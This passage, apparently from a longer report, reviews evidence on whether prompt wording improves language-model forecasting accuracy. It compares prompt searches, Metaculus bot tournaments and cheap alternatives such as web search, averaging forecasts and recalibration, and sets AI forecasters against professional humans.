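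Several prompts from earlier papers were also used without the material they were written for. The long superforecaster persona includes instructions to adjust the forecast to the latest news and to read the resolution criteria below, but only the question followed. Instructions about weighing evidence might matter more when a model is given new evidence.

The choice of questions also limits the results. On many of them, a model without current information could do little better than guess, and no prompt can change that much. If a prompt improved scores by 0.02 on half the questions and not at all on the rest, the average improvement would be 0.01, which the study would usually miss. Study 2 used the same 100 questions, so it can't show whether the results of Study 1 would hold on others.

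Schoenegger and colleagues report that the two harmful prompts reduced accuracy for all four models, but they don't give a table of each prompt's effect on each model. With about 100 forecasts per prompt and model, a 95% interval would extend about 0.022 either side of the average, so the study could easily miss moderate differences in how a prompt affects different models. Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, later found in tests that optimised prompts helped some models and not others.

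Newer models have since replaced all six in the study, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus analysis, describes steady improvement in forecasting by the most advanced models. A prompt that helped a 2024 model might add nothing to one that already considers base rates on its own. A newer model might also follow the Bayesian instructions well enough to benefit from them.

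## Have later tests agreed, and what cheap improvements do work?

Later experiments have mostly supported the findings of Schoenegger and colleagues. A new prompt sometimes improves one model's forecasts in one test, but the gain rarely carries over to other models or new questions. There is stronger evidence that newer models, access to news and statistical corrections improve forecasts.

A year before the 2025 study, Sarah Pratt and colleagues tried several approaches in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* and concluded that models still struggled, probably because the models tended to guess that most events would not happen.

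### Can a program find a better prompt?

Schoenegger and colleagues chose their short prompts before seeing any results. Wilson had a program search for good ones, in an experiment that Metaculus also published in June 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, helped by web research, proposed 25 prompts, and the program tried each on 112 open yes/no questions from Metaculus. Gemini then rewrote and combined the five best to make 25 more, guided by the reasoning behind a prompt's worst forecasts. Once the program had tried 100 prompts, Wilson tested the best few on 230 other questions.

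The models received recent news on every question, unlike those in the 2025 study. The baseline prompt was Metaculus's standard one, which is also much better than a one-sentence request. With it, the model writes down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

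None of the questions had resolved yet, so Wilson scored each forecast against the Metaculus crowd:

expected score = 100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

where p is the model's forecast and c the crowd's. Higher is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0. If the crowd says 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 27.8 and a forecast of 95% only 7.6. Copying the crowd on all 230 questions would have scored 38.8, the maximum.

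| Model | Standard prompt | Two best prompts from the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 (± 7.96) | 0.40 (± 7.09) and 11.72 (± 4.89) |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 (± 6.28) | 21.53 (± 4.02) and 19.72 (± 4.27) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 (± 3.90) | 16.28 (± 6.63) and 18.11 (± 3.52) |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The larger gain for GPT-4.1-nano was statistically significant, but this small model's starting score was below 0, the score it would have got by always forecasting 50%. GPT-4.1's gain is less certain, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored lower with both new prompts. Choosing the best of 100 prompts on only 112 questions also favors prompts that got lucky, which may be why the two finalists for GPT-4.1-nano performed so differently on new questions.

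The prompts found for GPT-4.1 also beat the standard prompt on two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but did worse than it on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wilson reports that many of the prompts tried were clearly worse than the standard one and stayed worse on the new questions.

With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored almost as well as GPT-4.1 did with the best of the 100 prompts tried in the search, so switching models helped about as much as searching for a better prompt.

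### Did the gain survive in live tournaments?

Metaculus runs regular tournaments for forecasting bots, which are programs that submit forecasts without human help. It enters many of its own bots, most of which differ only in their model. In autumn 2025 it ran GPT-4.1 with both the standard prompt and an optimised one. Metaculus (2026) reported that, over about 350 questions, the optimised prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the standard prompt averaged 4.71.

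Metaculus lists several possible reasons, all untested. The search rewarded agreement with the crowd instead of with actual outcomes, and some of the crowd's forecasts may have been out of date. It also scored prompts on single forecasts, whereas Metaculus's bots usually combine five in tournaments.

In spring 2026 the optimised prompt did better. It averaged 6.84 points and ranked seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, just ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at their standard settings. Scores are relative to the other bots, so 0 is average. No GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt reached the top twelve, where the lowest score was 5.89. If one took part, the optimised prompt beat it by at least 0.95 points, the reverse of the autumn result. But the 95% interval around 6.84 runs from 3.10 to 10.57, so gaps this small could easily be chance.

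Prompts with "Bayesian" in their title did significantly worse than the standard prompt in both the original search and its sequel, though only a few prompts had such titles. The models had fresh news to update on in the original search, so a lack of new evidence can't be the whole reason Bayesian instructions make forecasts worse.

### Do prompts matter more on other tasks?

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had six models predict the results of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, from their published plans. The models ranged from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, and the main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt tried two alternative prompts. One had the model consider a reference class of similar research, which is close to asking for a base rate, and the other had it weigh a mixture of scenarios. Neither consistently improved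 accuracy across the models.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise result, from seven models' forecasts of all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. One prompt asked for the most likely score first and then the probabilities of a win, draw or loss, while the other reversed the order. The average Brier scores differed by 0.0008, with a 95% interval from −0.0044 to 0.0029. These scores run from 0 to 2 because they add up the squared errors for three outcomes. On that scale, any real effect must be tiny. However, changing the order of the answers is a smaller intervention than giving a model a new way to reason.

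Instructions may matter more when a model works through many steps. Murphy tested this with an agent, a model that searches and uses other tools for up to ten steps before it forecasts. At each step, the agent wrote down its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy compared it with an otherwise identical agent that kept no such summary. The measure was the Brier Index:

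Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Higher scores on this index are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. The running summary raised the index by 3.00 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.99 for Gemini 3 Flash, and both gains were statistically significant. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 (−0.42).

Most of the gain came from prediction-market questions, where the agents could see the market's estimate. The summary cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score on these questions from about 0.045 to 0.025. Without the summary, the agent did worse than if it had just repeated the market's estimate, so the summary may have helped partly by keeping the agent from moving away from an estimate that was already good.

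### What else is cheap?

Several other changes take little more effort than rewriting a prompt. The results below come from different tests, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Extra cost | Best available result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model or more reasoning | Little work, but often a higher price per answer | More reasoning won in 8 of 8 pairs of bots | Strong when models have news |
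| Web search | About $0.11 per forecast | Brier score 0.023 lower on football (0–2 scale) | Good, but the size varies widely |
| Averaging several forecasts | One more query for each extra forecast | Brier score 0.005 lower on football (0–2 scale) | Good, but often a small gain |
| Showing models each other's forecasts | At least one more query per model | Helped different models, but not copies of one model | One experiment |
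| Recalibration | Almost nothing once enough past forecasts have resolved | Brier score 0.016 lower on yes/no questions | Good for some models, absent for others |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | More research on each question | Correlation with scores of +0.38 in one season and +0.02 in the next | Weak |

**Newer models and more reasoning.** In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus entered bots in its tournament that used the same prompt but different models. The o1 bot came first and the GPT-4o bot came second to last. A hobbyist's bot that also used GPT-4o came eighth, so the software around the model (the scaffolding) mattered too.

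Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers, also made a difference. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.32 points at high effort and 4.56 at the standard setting. Schoenegger and colleagues had found no advantage for reasoning models, but the models they tested were given no news. Vivalt also tested models without search and got mixed results. Lower effort, combined with a tighter limit on output, raised the average squared error by about 9% for two models but slightly reduced it for others.

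Vivalt's comparison of models gave a clearer result. On the 21 most recent papers, the average squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. Most of that improvement came between GPT-5.1 and the next models, and the newer models differed little from one another.

**Search.** The football test ran the same models on the same matches with and without web access. Access improved the Brier score by 0.0228 (95% interval 0.0044 to 0.0403). Some models often didn't use it, and one searched in only 48% of the forecasts where it could.

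Web access probably helps partly because it lets the models find other people's forecasts. The share of the models' explanations that mentioned betting odds or markets was 60 percentage points higher with web access. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the seven, scored 0.497 shortly before kick-off, almost the same as the bookmakers' 0.498.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes a much larger effect from search. Its system combines repeated searches, several independent forecasts, a supervising model that settles disagreements, and recalibration. According to Metaculus, removing search made the system's Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. The full system scored 0.100 on 64 live questions, so if the comparison used the same questions, the score without search was about 0.36. That is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, which suggests that the system became confidently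 wrong without news.

The choice of search provider seems to matter less. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used DeepSeek-R1 with different research set-ups. The bots with the two best providers scored almost the same, and the interval for the bot with AskNews, the usual provider, overlapped with the interval for the bot that did no research.

**Averaging.** The gain from averaging follows from the arithmetic of the Brier score:

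Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

Suppose two forecasts are 60% and 80% and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain of 0.01 equals the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event didn't happen. Averaging therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, but it helps little when the forecasts are close together.

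In the football test, the seven models gave very similar probabilities (their average correlation was 0.94), so combining them gained only 0.0047 over the average model. In Murphy's tests, five attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same market question typically varied by 9 percentage points without the running summary, so averaging them could gain a little under 0.01. With the summary, they varied by 3 points, so averaging could gain only about 0.001.

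Adding weak forecasters can make the average worse. When Metaculus combined the best bots from spring 2026, teams of two to ten did better against human professionals than the top bot alone, but larger teams did worse.

More elaborate ways to combine forecasts have had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* reports a meaningful gain from its supervising model, but when Murphy tried a similar step in preliminary tests, it did worse than a simple average. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), models revised their forecasts after seeing one another's. This improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones, probably because identical models had less new information to offer each other.

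**Recalibration.** Some models are habitually too confident or too cautious, and a formula fitted to their past forecasts can correct this. The usual method, Platt scaling, adjusts the odds:

new odds = k × (old odds)ᵇ

If k is 1 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. If b is 0.5, it becomes 60%. A k below 1 lowers every forecast, which suits a model that tends to overestimate the chance of a Yes. So if base-rate prompts helped partly by lowering forecasts, recalibration could produce that part of the gain directly.

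Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions from the first half of 2025. That is about as much as Base Rate First gained in the 2025 study, and Platt scaling needs no extra queries. But the right correction depends on the model. Murphy saw small gains for Kimi K2.5 and no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In spring 2026, bots that automatically pushed their forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to score worse (correlation −0.30), though this could be chance.

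**Explicit base rates.** Metaculus surveys bot makers after each season and compares their methods with their scores. Among prize winners in autumn 2025, bots that calculated base rates rigorously tended to do better, with a correlation of +0.38. In the next survey, in spring 2026, Metaculus found a correlation of only +0.02, and none of the 33 features it tested was significant after correction.

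According to the surveys, the top 15 prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the bottom half of the winners. By spring, the correlation between cost and score was weak (+0.17) and not statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would not show that spending more improves forecasts, because makers with larger budgets may also build better bots in other ways.

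### How close are AI forecasters to the best humans?

Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. To score each question, it divides the bots' probability for the actual outcome by the professionals' probability, takes the natural logarithm of the result, and multiplies by 100. A negative score means the professionals did better.

The bot team averaged −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. This means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did in 2025, and about 1% less in 2026. The 95% interval for the spring result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so 99 questions were too few to show which team was better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

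Scaffolding has become more important. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot came first in early 2025 and second the next quarter, but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with more elaborate scaffolding beat a plain bot using a comparable model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that this advantage equals about nine months of model progress.

On ForecastBench, several AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity" with them. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's research, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Today's models answered later questions, so the result depends on how well the benchmark adjusts for differences in difficulty. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts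 in autumn 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison.
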